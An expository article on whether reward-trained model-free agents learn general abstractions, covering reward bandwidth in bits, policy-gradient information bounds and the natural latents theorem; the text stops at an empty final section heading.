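# Reward Bandwidth and Whether Model-Free Agents Learn General Abstractions of the World

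## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that scores how well the program is doing. Much of the rest of modern machine learning trains programs to predict the missing part of a text, image or video from the part they are shown. Prediction gives the program more correction. A program that guesses a missing patch of an image can compare every pixel of its guess with the truth, whereas a program that learns Go from the results of its games may get one number for a whole game. Researchers disagree about whether such a number, over very many trials, can lead a program to form general concepts of the world it acts in, such as object, count and distance, or whether the program only learns a collection of habits that happen to bring reward.

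### Learning from reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the setting as two systems, an agent and an environment, that take turns. At time $t$ the agent receives an observation $O_t$ and outputs an action $A_t$, which may depend on everything it has seen and done so far. The environment receives the action and returns the next observation. It also emits a reward $R_t$, which is a scalar (a single number). For AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, the reward in Go was 0 at every move before the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

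The agent's objective is a high return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

An agent's policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under that policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following the policy. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods by which of these functions a neural network approximates.

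Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. The agent acts, sees what return follows, and makes the actions that preceded good returns more likely. Raw returns are a noisy guide, since in a position that was already won nearly every move precedes a win. Most versions therefore weight each action by its advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is how much better the action does than the policy's average from the same situation. The change to the network's weights $\theta$ after one step is then proportional to

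$$A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$$

The gradient on the right gives the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely, and the advantage multiplies it by a positive or negative number. The reward affects this update only through that one number, which is why people worry that it carries too little information.

Value-learning methods estimate $Q$ and pick the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in $s'$. The learner moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The second term is the network's estimate for the next situation, so the learner corrects one estimate with another that is slightly better informed. This is called bootstrapping. It gives the learner a target at every step, even in a game that gives reward only at the end, though each target is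 a single number. Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches. One network, the critic, estimates values, and another, the actor, uses those estimates to update a policy.

Both approaches are model-free because neither requires the agent to predict what it will observe next. A model-based agent learns how the environment responds to actions and uses what it has learned to plan. "Model-free" describes only the training, so a model-free agent's network could in principle still contain a detailed world model, meaning internal structure from which one could recover the environment's states or how they change.

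### Learning by prediction

A predictive learner is generally trained to predict a hidden part of its input from the rest, so nobody has to label the data. Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), by Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra, gives the example of a sentence with two blanks, in which something chases something in the savanna. To fill the blanks well, a system has to learn that lions and cheetahs chase antelope and wildebeest there, while cats chase mice in kitchens. A language model scores every word in its vocabulary for each blank, and training uses the hidden word to correct all the scores. LeCun and Misra conclude that this kind of training uses far more feedback than reinforcement learning does.

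Some predictive learners predict an encoding of the input, a list of numbers that another part of the network computes from it, rather than the raw pixels. The best-known design of this kind is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Its obvious failure is collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same numbers, making the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) reports a subtler failure that matters more for the comparison with reward. In its synthetic environment, a JEPA did not encode a feature that good control depended on, because the feature was unpredictable. Prediction, like reward, can therefore miss important features, so it would be a mistake to treat whatever a predictor learns as the correct list of concepts.

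### Measuring information

A signal is thin if it carries little information, which is measured in bits. One bit is what an observer learns from the result of one fair coin toss.

Entropy is the average number of bits an observer learns by seeing an outcome. If the outcomes have probabilities $p_i$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin, because most tosses land as the observer expected. A reward that is nearly always 0 has low entropy for the same reason.

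Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable gives about another: $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$, the uncertainty about $X$ minus the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin behind a screen and calls out the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. The toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and about 0.47 bits remain after the call, so the call gives about 0.53 bits about the toss. Mutual information is a more useful measure for reward than entropy, because a reward full of random noise can have high entropy and still reveal almost nothing about which actions were good.

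Reward bandwidth is the number of bits the reward can deliver to the learner per step or per episode (one run from start to finish, such as one game).

### Abstractions, and why it matters who shares them

A network's representation is the set of internal activations it computes from its input before it chooses an action or makes a prediction. An abstraction is a summary of the world that keeps some distinctions between situations and drops the rest. In Echchahed and Castro's example, a self-driving car's representation should keep the positions and speeds of other vehicles and the state of the traffic lights, but not the colour of the buildings. They say that a representation that keeps too much slows learning, while one that keeps too little prevents the agent from learning the best policy.

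*On the necessity of abstraction*, by Konidaris, argues that agents need abstractions because they face a dilemma. An agent that can solve many kinds of problem needs rich senses and a wide range of movements, but many problems are feasible to solve only in a formulation suited to that particular problem. Konidaris concludes that general intelligence requires the ability to form task-specific abstractions. Reward might be expected to produce abstractions of this kind, but it is much less clear whether an agent would also form ones that remain useful beyond the task.

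The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the physical world has a broad class of lasting abstractions on which many different minds, including many kinds of agents under selection pressure, will roughly converge, and that these are mostly the ones humans already use.

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, stated it this way in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. One of Wentworth's examples is a water bottle, which contains an astronomical number of particles but whose position and orientation take six numbers to describe. Wentworth's explanation of the convergence is that only a little of the information in any small part of the world reaches parts far away, and what does reach them is the summary worth having. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of this research programme, treats the mathematical account as a hypothesis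 of its own, separate from the claim that learners converge. One could be right and the other wrong. (The later mathematics centres on objects known as natural latents.)

The question matters in practice to people who hope to read a network's goals from its internals. In the post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes a three-step plan for a future in which researchers have very good tools for looking inside networks. They would find the system's internal concept of what they want it to aim at, such as what the user intends, then find the internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal, and point that process at that concept. The plan depends on the system having that concept in a form people can recognise. *Alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis* adds that the closer a system's concepts are to human ones, the less effort it takes to specify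 the target.

The plan is meant for systems that pursue goals, and reward is a standard way to train them. If the hypothesis held only for predictors, the plan would have weak support for the systems that need it. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked Wentworth which agents the hypothesis covers, and Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not yet address this. Wentworth also pointed out that good behaviour alone does not guarantee convergence, because an agent could scramble all its inputs, carry what looks like noise through the middle of the network, unscramble it at the end and still act optimally. He guessed that any convergence comes from selection favouring strategies that keep working when the data or the network's weights change a little.

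### Two questions and two starting positions

The dispute over reward conflates two questions. The first, about quantity, is whether reward provides enough information to shape a representation in a feasible number of trials. The second, about direction, is whether reward pushes the learner towards the same distinctions that prediction does. Answering one does not settle the other. A robot whose reward is its battery level to six decimal places might receive many bits at each step, nearly all of them about the battery rather than the room. A network that receives only a win-or-loss result per game might learn quite general concepts over many millions of games if it could not win without them.

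Claims that an agent "has" an abstraction also vary in strength. A theorem can show that the training signal requires the abstraction, meaning that no agent could score well without it. A weaker argument shows that the abstraction is useful or easy to learn, so an agent will probably learn it but could still do well without it. An experimenter can also find the abstraction in a particular trained network, often with a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen variable from the network's activations. A successful probe does not show that the training signal required the abstraction.

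Silver and colleagues make a claim of the "required" kind. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, and their argument depends mostly on the complexity of the environment. A squirrel that maximises food has to recognise good nuts, remember where it cached them and mislead other squirrels about the location. On this view, the exact reward hardly matters. In a world as complex as ours, an agent that earned +1 for each round pebble it collected might need to understand tides and persuade people to help.

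They separately conjecture that powerful agents that learn by trial and error will acquire such abilities in practice. They offer no guarantee about how many trials learning takes, and they accept that one can construct environments in which it fails. Their leading example is AlphaZero, which discovered new openings and a subtle sense of shape in Go from wins and losses alone. But AlphaZero searches ahead using the rules of the game, so it provides little evidence about model-free agents. They also cite agents that learned Atari games from the score, which are a closer match.

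LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, became the best-known advocate of the opposite view. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) responds directly to Silver and colleagues and describes scalar rewards as "low-information feedback". LeCun argues that the agent cannot inspect the reward function, because it sits in the environment. The agent can only act and observe the reward, so it has to estimate from repeated trials how the reward would change if it acted differently. Model-free learning therefore needs an enormous number of trials, even for fairly simple skills. A model-based agent could do better, but LeCun asks how its model is trained. If the model learns by predicting observations, prediction sets the values of most of the network's parameters, and reward plays a minor part. LeCun has also roughly estimated, in bits, how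 much less information reward provides than prediction.

The argument had by then been running for years, partly through jokes. LeCun had compared intelligence to a cake in which reinforcement learning was the cherry, and DeepMind researchers responded with a picture of a cake covered in cherries (Synced, 2019).

The two sides partly agree about prediction. Silver and colleagues consider the objection that the reward signal is "too impoverished", and reply that an effective agent may also use other signals from its experience, including predictions of what it will observe. They regard prediction as a means to reward, and note that prediction alone provides no principle for choosing actions. LeCun takes the same predictions as evidence that reward is not what builds the knowledge. A model-free agent has no predictive training, so in its case the two sides disagree about whether reward can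 build that knowledge. The part of Silver and colleagues' reply that still applies to such an agent is their point about bootstrapping, that value estimates, once learned, act as a rich secondary signal from which the agent can learn deeper associations. Vamplew and colleagues, in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object on different grounds, arguing that a single number cannot properly represent several goals at once.

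### The counting world

A small artificial world makes both questions concrete. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, built an environment whose observations are colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing between 0 and 8 objects. An image with no objects is entirely dark. At the start of an episode, the environment picks one shape (triangle, disk, square or bar) and one colour, and keeps both until the episode ends. Each action adds or removes one object, except that the count stays the same if the action would take it above 8 or below 0. After every action, the environment picks new positions for all the objects.

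The reward is 1 when the image shows exactly four objects and 0 otherwise. An episode runs for one extra step after the count reaches four, because otherwise the learner would never see a reward of 1. Yu and colleagues gathered their data with random actions, so their network learned to fit the reward as a label and did not have to choose actions to obtain it. A model-free agent could act in the same world under the same rules.

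The parts of the image differ in whether they are predictable and whether they affect the reward. Once an object has appeared, its shape and colour are perfectly predictable for the rest of the episode, but they never affect the reward. The new positions are unpredictable and don't affect the reward either. The count changes in a regular way with the agent's actions, and it alone determines the reward.

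## How many bits a scalar reward can carry

LeCun (2017), in the slides *A Path to AI*, estimated how much information a machine has to predict on each trial under three kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, it predicts an occasional scalar reward, which amounts to a few bits. In supervised learning, it predicts something a person has supplied, such as the category of an image, which amounts to between 10 and 10,000 bits. In self-supervised learning, it might predict the next frames of a video, which amounts to millions of bits, though LeCun warned on one slide that these are "unreliable bits". LeCun (2019), in *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning*, repeated the figures without the warning. The warning matters because many of the bits in a video frame describe noise or detail that no agent needs.

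LeCun counts bits because he thinks larger machines can be trained when they have more to predict. The 2017 slides quote Geoffrey Hinton, who reasoned that a brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses and lives for about $10^9$ seconds, so it needs something like $10^5$ constraints per second, and only perception supplies that many. A reward of one bit per second would add up to $10^9$ bits in a lifetime, or one bit for every 100,000 synapses. That is too little to set each synapse separately, but a single bit can change many connections at once, as in a policy-gradient update.

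### A ceiling on what one update can learn

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article by John Schulman, turns "a few bits" into a bound for policy-gradient methods. Schulman treats each episode as a message about an unknown reward function $R$ (the whole rule that assigns rewards, rather than one reward). In a mathematics problem, not knowing $R$ amounts to not knowing which answers the grader will accept. The agent produces a trajectory $\tau$, the full record of what it observed and did, and receives one reward at the end. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, then changes the weights in proportion to

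$$G = S \cdot \text{Adv}, \qquad S = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

The vector $S$ has one entry per weight, so in a large network it has billions of entries. The advantage of the whole episode, $\text{Adv}$, is a single number.

The training history determines the current policy, and the policy produces the trajectory before the grader scores it. Two reward functions that fit the history equally well would therefore give the same distributions of trajectories and of $S$. In symbols, $I(S;R\,|\,\text{history}) = 0$.

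The next step uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem which says that no calculation on a message can add information about its source. The learner computes $G$ from $S$ and the advantage, so

$$I(G;R\,|\,\text{history}) \le I\big((S,\text{Adv});R\,|\,\text{history}\big)$$

The right-hand side splits into the information that $S$ gives about $R$, which is zero, and the information that the advantage adds once $S$ is known. And no variable can give more information about something else than its own entropy. So

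$$I(G;R\,|\,\text{history}) \le I(\text{Adv};R\,|\,S,\text{history}) \le H(\text{Adv})$$

If the advantage can take $B$ different values, its entropy is at most $\log_2 B$ bits. A pass/fail reward therefore carries at most 1 bit per episode, regardless of the number of weights in the network or the length of the episode.

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that $S$ and $R$ are independent. If an arcade game displays the score on the screen, the observations reveal the reward, so the trajectory carries information about $R$. Schulman also points out that the agent may learn far less than the ceiling allows. If the initial policy never earns any reward, the advantage is always the same, so its entropy is zero and the agent learns nothing.

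### Working the numbers

A pass/fail reward has entropy $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits, where $p$ is the pass rate, the probability that an attempt succeeds. A label gives the learner the right answer, which provides $-\log_2 p$ bits if the learner had assigned that answer probability $p$.

| Pass rate | Bits from a label | Bits from pass/fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.011 |
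| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

At a pass rate of 0.001, the label carries nearly 900 times as much information as the reward, because the learner almost always fails and a failure hardly narrows down the right answer.

A label never carries less information on average than a pass/fail verdict on the same question, because anyone who knows the right answer can also work out whether an attempt passed. Extending the table to 0.9 would seem to contradict this, giving 0.15 bits for the label and 0.47 for the reward, but the two columns measure different things. The label column gives the surprise of one particular label, while the reward column averages over both outcomes. A learner that is 90% sure of an answer is occasionally very surprised by the label, and counting those cases raises the label's average to at least 0.47 bits.

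The reward is most informative at a pass rate of one half, so trainers can get more information from it by choosing problems of the right difficulty. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), which proposes steering training towards that rate, calculates the entropy for groups of eight attempts at a problem. A group with four successes carries 1 bit per attempt, a group with two carries 0.81 and a group with one carries 0.54. Self-play has a similar effect in board games, because two equal players each win about half the time.

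Schulman adds up the bits for whole training runs. One of his experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so at 1 bit per attempt the rewards could provide at most about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, went through 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. That makes about 5.3 million attempts, and therefore at most about 5.3 million bits.

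The first total is quite loose. If each problem has one right answer and the grader looks only at the final answer, attempts that end in the same answer get the same reward. When the 32 attempts produce $M$ different answers, at most one of those answers is right, so only $M+1$ patterns of reward are possible. Since $M$ is at most 32, the group's rewards can carry at most $\log_2 33$, or about 5 bits rather than 32, and the run's ceiling falls to about 50,000 bits.

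Agents that learn from pixels get reward more often, but their observations still contain far more bits than their rewards. If an agent acts for 100,000 steps and receives −1, 0 or +1 after each, its rewards carry at most $100{,}000 \times \log_2 3$, or about 158,000 bits. A single greyscale frame of 84 by 84 pixels, with eight bits per pixel, holds about 56,000 raw bits, so all the rewards together could be stored in three frames. In a game where one step in fifty brings +1 and the rest bring nothing, the rewards would carry about 14,000 bits, a quarter of one frame. Raw bits overstate the information in the frames, however, because successive frames are nearly identical and could be compressed a great deal.

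### The ceiling is on knowledge of the reward function

Schulman's derivation limits how much an update can reveal about $R$, but not how much it can reveal about the environment's dynamics, meaning how situations change in response to actions. The same derivation fails at the first step for the dynamics, because the trajectory contains every observation the agent made. Those observations depend on the dynamics, so $S$ does too. For example, two worlds with identical rewards but different images would produce different updates.

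A learner finds out how well it did through a feedback channel and receives observations through an input channel. A predictive learner receives the same data through both, because each frame is first a target to predict and then an input for predicting the next one. A model-free agent receives frames only as input. LeCun's estimates compare feedback channels, but an agent that plays from pixels has as wide an input channel as a video predictor.

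That observations enter the update doesn't guarantee that they leave anything behind in the weights. For a fixed policy, the average of $S$ over all trajectories is exactly zero, because making some trajectories more likely makes others less likely by the same total. If the advantage had nothing to do with what happened in the episode, the updates would cancel out over time. The average update equals the covariance of $S$ with the advantage:

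$$\mathbb{E}[S\cdot\text{Adv}] = \text{Cov}(S,\text{Adv})$$

On average, a feature of the world shapes the policy to the extent that responding to it raises or lowers the return. In the counting world, the reward is 1 when the image shows exactly four objects, so responding to the number of objects changes the return, but responding to their colour doesn't. The reward carries at most one bit, but it selects among computations that get their information from a 4,096-pixel image.

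How many bits the agent needs depends on its prior knowledge. If it can already count objects and only has to find out which of nine counts brings reward, it needs $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2 bits, which a handful of well-chosen trials could supply. If it instead treats every image as unrelated to the others, it needs far more. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ ways to sort a million images into rewarding and unrewarding ones, so it needs a million bits, one per image, and those bits don't help it predict whether a new image will be rewarding. Real networks start somewhere between these extremes. They have a built-in tendency to treat similar images alike, which supplies much of the information that the rewards can't.

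Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, make the dependence on need precise. They separate the environment $\mathcal{E}$, which may take infinitely many bits to describe, from a learning target $\chi$, which is whatever the agent sets out to learn. With 1,024 biased coins and a reward for heads, describing every bias exactly would take infinitely many bits, but naming the best coin takes only 10. Regret is the reward an agent forgoes, compared with the best possible policy, while it learns. Provided that the agent doesn't lose information about its target as it goes, they prove that

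$$\text{Regret} \le \sqrt{I(\chi;\mathcal{E})\sum_t \Gamma_t} + \text{Regret}(\pi_\chi)$$

Here $\pi_\chi$ is the policy an agent would follow if it knew the target. $\Gamma_t$ is the square of the reward the agent expects to lose at step $t$, relative to that policy, divided by the bits it gains about the target. An agent with a small target can do well on few bits. The theorem counts all the information the agent observes, not just the reward, so it doesn't show that a pass/fail signal is enough. But it does show that the information in the reward should be compared with the size of the target rather than the size of the world.

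Value-learning methods depend on the dynamics more directly, because the target for each estimate includes the estimated value of the next state. In the counting world with $\gamma = 0.9$, an image with four objects has a value of 1, one with three has a value of 0.9 and one with two has a value of 0.81. Once the learner has estimates like these, adding an object to an image of two gives a target of 0.81, while removing one gives a target of about 0.66. The reward is 0 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from where the actions lead, and an accurate value estimate has to reflect something about the transitions. Images with three and five objects have the same value, since both are one step from four, but their best actions are opposite, so a network that estimates $Q$ has to distinguish them.

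A wide input channel still leaves it open what an agent will keep. DQN is a value-learning agent that DeepMind trained on Atari games. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the video frames reveal enormous amounts about the game, and the design leads the agent to retain what bears on its action values and ignore the rest. It stores recent frames in a memory called a replay buffer, but the network's weights learn from them only through value targets. DQN's knowledge of a game may be narrow, then, but if so the choice of what to estimate is at least as much to blame as the number of bits in the score. Low feedback bandwidth makes learning slow. Whether the resulting representation is poor depends on which distinctions the agent needs in order to estimate values or choose actions, and a bit count contains nothing about that. (How much a finished optimal policy reveals about its environment is a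 different quantity again.)

### Getting more out of an episode

The simplest way to raise the limit on bits per episode is to give more rewards. An episode of 1,000 steps with a pass/fail verdict on each step could carry up to 1,000 bits instead of one, and a graded score increases the number of values the advantage can take. But someone has to supply the extra verdicts, and a program that can check a final answer often can't judge a half-finished argument.

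A critic can divide a single final reward among the steps without any additional rewards. Let $p(s)$ be the probability that the policy will succeed from situation $s$. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) shows that, when the reward is success itself and each action has one definite result, the advantage of a step equals the change it makes in $p$. If one token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model's solution raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.5, its advantage is 0.25, and it supplies one of the $-\log_2 0.25 = 2$ bits that were still missing. The paper argues that GRPO, a popular algorithm without a critic, gets the same kind of step-level credit by comparing groups of attempts at the same problem. Both methods make better use of the bits in the rewards, but neither adds information about the reward function, since the critic's estimates come from rewards that the learner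 had already received.

Hindsight replay lets a learner get more information from failures. Synced reports that Pieter Abbeel, a reinforcement-learning researcher at Berkeley, used it in 2017 to answer LeCun's complaint about sparse reward. Suppose a robot tries to push a block to a target and the block ends up somewhere else. The robot rewrites the record as though the block's final position had been the target, which turns the failure into a success at a different goal. To do this, the robot must be able to work out the reward for any goal, so it has little left to learn about the reward function. The additional bits are about how its actions move blocks.

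Other algorithms replace the reward with a richer target. DeepMind's later Go programs trained their networks to imitate the move probabilities from their own search, and a reader commenting on the Dwarkesh podcast's website estimates that this signal carries hundreds of bits per game. The search gets those bits by using the known rules of Go, which a model-free agent doesn't have. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes a similar method for language models. The researchers trained a teacher model on sparse rewards, then trained a small student on the teacher's judgement of every token. They wanted mathematical guarantees about accuracy on new problems, and those guarantees were about 15% weaker on average when the student was trained directly on reward.

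Schulman allows that the figure of 1 bit per episode may apply only to policy-gradient algorithms, since a model-based learner also trains on its observations. Those observations give it information about the world, but if they don't reveal the reward, no algorithm can get more than 1 bit about the reward function from one pass/fail verdict, because nothing else it receives depends on that function.

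### Whether the shortage matters

The philosopher Toby Ord has made the most detailed case that it does, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Companies first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then train it further with rewards. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so an untrained model can learn up to that much from each token of text. Once a model has learned how common each token is, it can still learn about 11 bits per token, and for most of pretraining the figure is nearer 3. Ord checks this figure using GPT-4, which he assumes has about $10^{12}$ parameters, holding some $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens. Dividing the bits by the tokens again gives about 3 bits per token.

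Reward training on long problems provides very little information per token by comparison. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a reward, which works out to less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that the longest tasks AI agents could manage in 2025 took a million tokens per attempt, which would mean less than a millionth of a bit per token.

Low pass rates are a separate problem from long episodes, and they make matters worse. A learner that begins by guessing among 100,000 answers has to improve its pass rate tenfold five times to become reliable. During the first four of those improvements, a pass/fail reward carries less than half a bit per attempt, and at the start it carries almost nothing. Updates are also erratic. At a pass rate of 0.001, about 97% of groups of 32 attempts contain no success, so methods that compare attempts within a group get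 no signal from them, and the occasional success causes a sudden large update. This is why companies increasingly train a model on examples of the desired behaviour first, which raises the pass rate enough for rewards to be informative.

Reward training works very well on language models, though it should barely work if only the number of bits mattered. The best explanation is that its few bits concern exactly what the trainer wants, which is a good solution. Predicting text, by contrast, teaches a model about every token, including the wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board (Ord's example of a low-value bit).

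Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trace a version of this explanation through the algorithm. When a model makes $k$ attempts at a problem, it produces a lot of text, but the useful information is in the rewards, which carry at most $k \cdot H(\text{reward})$ bits. Only features of the text that help solve the problem correlate with high reward, so their influence accumulates over new attempts while the influence of irrelevant features averages out. A model that learns by copying a worked solution can't tell which features matter, so it has to store them all. The researchers therefore predicted that reward training would need less capacity in the network, and they raised a pretrained model's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters.

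This answers the charge of inefficiency for pretrained models, but targeted bits may not help a model learn general abstractions, because a bit that concerns only the task at hand gives no direct reason to learn anything else. Ord suspects that the shortage of information leads to a lack of breadth. He points to DeepMind's early Atari agents, which became superhuman at single games but usually got worse at one game when they trained on another. He also notes that his figures for both kinds of training are upper limits, which a learner may not reach.

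The explanation also depends on a good starting point. Thirteen parameters are enough to adjust a model that can already read and do arithmetic, but no one expects them to be enough for a model to learn English. An agent that learns from reward alone has to learn everything, including how to see, from the same low-bandwidth signal. LeCun cites a learner that took 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach a level on Atari games that people reach in 15 minutes, though people start out knowing how to see and what a ladder is for.

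Learning from scratch can fail even when the rewards carry enough bits. Suppose 3 positions in a string of 100 binary digits determine a yes/no answer, which is "yes" when an odd number of the three are 1. There are 161,700 ways to choose the positions, so identifying the right ones takes about 17 bits. A learner that guesses at random is right half the time, so each reward carries a full bit. In principle, a few dozen attempts would be enough to identify the positions. But a learner that has found two of the three is still right only half the time, so its rewards don't show that it is getting closer.

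*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves a result of this kind for functions that depend on a few positions in a long input. The proof measures how much the policy gradient would change if a different function were the target. When the reward comes only at the end, the gradient hardly changes, so it can't separate the relevant positions from the irrelevant ones. In the example with three positions, the learner lacks a signal for partial progress. Labels would not help there, because a pass/fail reward on a yes/no question already reveals the right answer.

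## Whether convergence proofs built on prediction apply to reward learners

Even if reward carried many bits of information, an agent trained on it might learn different distinctions from those a predictor learns. Several theorems show that different learners in the same world will form the same abstractions, but the proofs assume learners that predict what they observe. Some of the steps fail when the learner has only a reward, so the theorems can't be assumed to hold for every capable system.

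### When two predictors must share a concept

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be certain that its concepts have counterparts in another agent's model. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Each model describes at least two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as the states of two distant regions of a gas. It also contains a latent variable $\Lambda$, which the agent uses to explain the observables but doesn't observe directly. Alice's latent $\Lambda^A$ and Bob's latent $\Lambda^B$ can be completely different quantities.

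The agents have to agree on the observables, meaning that their models $M^A$ and $M^B$ give every outcome the same probability:

$$P[X=x\,|\,M^A] = P[X=x\,|\,M^B] \quad \text{for all } x$$

Both latents also have to satisfy mediation. Once an agent knows the latent, learning $X_1$ gives it no further information about $X_2$:

$$P[X_1,X_2\,|\,\Lambda] = P[X_1\,|\,\Lambda]\;P[X_2\,|\,\Lambda]$$

Redundancy is an extra condition on Alice's latent alone. Either observable has to be enough, by itself, to work out the latent's value, with at most a small uncertainty $\varepsilon$ left over:

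$$H(\Lambda^A\,|\,X_i) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for each } i$$

A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good example. Measuring any one region reveals the temperature, and once it is known, the detailed state of one region gives almost no further information about a distant one.

The central result is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but the exact case has a short proof. Suppose $\Lambda$ is a mediator and $\Lambda'$ is redundant, so that $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. Given any value of $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. So $\Lambda'$ is constant for each value of $\Lambda$, which makes it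 a function of $\Lambda$.

When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up to a bound:

$$H(\Lambda'\,|\,\Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Both batches usually have the same median (whether heads or tails came up more often), so the median is redundant, with an error of about 0.058 bits. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so it must determine the median to within about 0.12 bits.

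If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and since Bob's latent is a mediator, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. Bob's latent can therefore be translated into Alice's. Among mediators, only natural latents guarantee this whatever mediator Bob uses. He could use $X_1$ itself, since $X_2$ gives no further information about $X_1$ once $X_1$ is known, or similarly he could use $X_2$. Alice's latent would therefore have to be a function of each of them alone, which is the redundancy condition.

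Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined from each observable alone and accounts for all the dependence between the observables. The guarantee is also less robust than the bound suggests. The bound allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth has acknowledged that the theorems can fail under small disagreements about the observables.

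### The premises without prediction

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss reward learners, so applying their premises to one is an inference from the theorem rather than a published result.

Agreement on observables can't be checked directly for a model-free agent, because neither a policy nor a value function assigns probabilities to observations that could be compared with Alice's distribution. We can avoid this problem, since the central result is about random variables and its proof doesn't require anyone to believe the distribution they follow. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ follow the true statistics of the environment, and let $\Lambda^B$ be the agent's internal activations after it has seen both. There is then only one distribution, and the question is whether $\Lambda^B$ is a mediator.

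Suppose a network compresses $X_1$ into a code $Z$ and predicts $X_2$ from $Z$ as well as anyone could from $X_1$ itself. Then $Z$ contains all the information $X_1$ has about $X_2$, so $Z$ is a mediator and must determine any natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell also suggest, informally, that predictors with limited internal bandwidth will tend to represent natural latents.

A reward learner can act optimally without a mediator. Its activations only need enough information to choose the best action, and given those activations, $X_1$ and $X_2$ can remain dependent in any way that doesn't affect that choice. Without a mediator, the theorem gives no reason to expect the natural latent. The agent might still have it, since a copy of the whole input is trivially a mediator, but the agent wouldn't need it to maximize reward.

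Redundancy in the environment doesn't depend on how the agent learns, and it gives a separate reason for convergence. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems whose reasoning can't depend on any single input will tend to track natural latents, because a natural latent determines every redundant variable. This applies to some reward learners. A robot with unreliable cameras does better if it can read an obstacle's position from whichever camera is working. But it gains nothing from tracking the wallpaper, however many cameras show it.

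The theorem leaves some questions open even for predictors. The critical review *Natural Abstractions*, by Chan, Lang and Jenner, predates it but raises two objections that still apply. One is that information theory doesn't account for how a network encodes information. If Bob stores an encrypted version of Alice's concept, hers is still a function of his, but nobody could compute it in practice. A proof that the information is present therefore doesn't show that a probe could find it.

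Their other objection is that the answer depends on how one divides the world into observables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. The side is redundant, because one can infer it from either particle's position. But a physicist might instead describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and one can't infer the side from the distance. Wentworth replied that physics is local, which strongly favours some divisions over others. The reviewers were unconvinced, because descriptions by centre of mass are ordinary.

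They also complained that the programme had produced few experiments, that its theorems did not directly support many of its main claims, and that its results relied on infinite limits. The 2025 theorem avoids infinite limits, but it still assumes that the agents have already learned accurate models. It doesn't show that any training process produces the latents it describes.

### Shape and colour in the counting world

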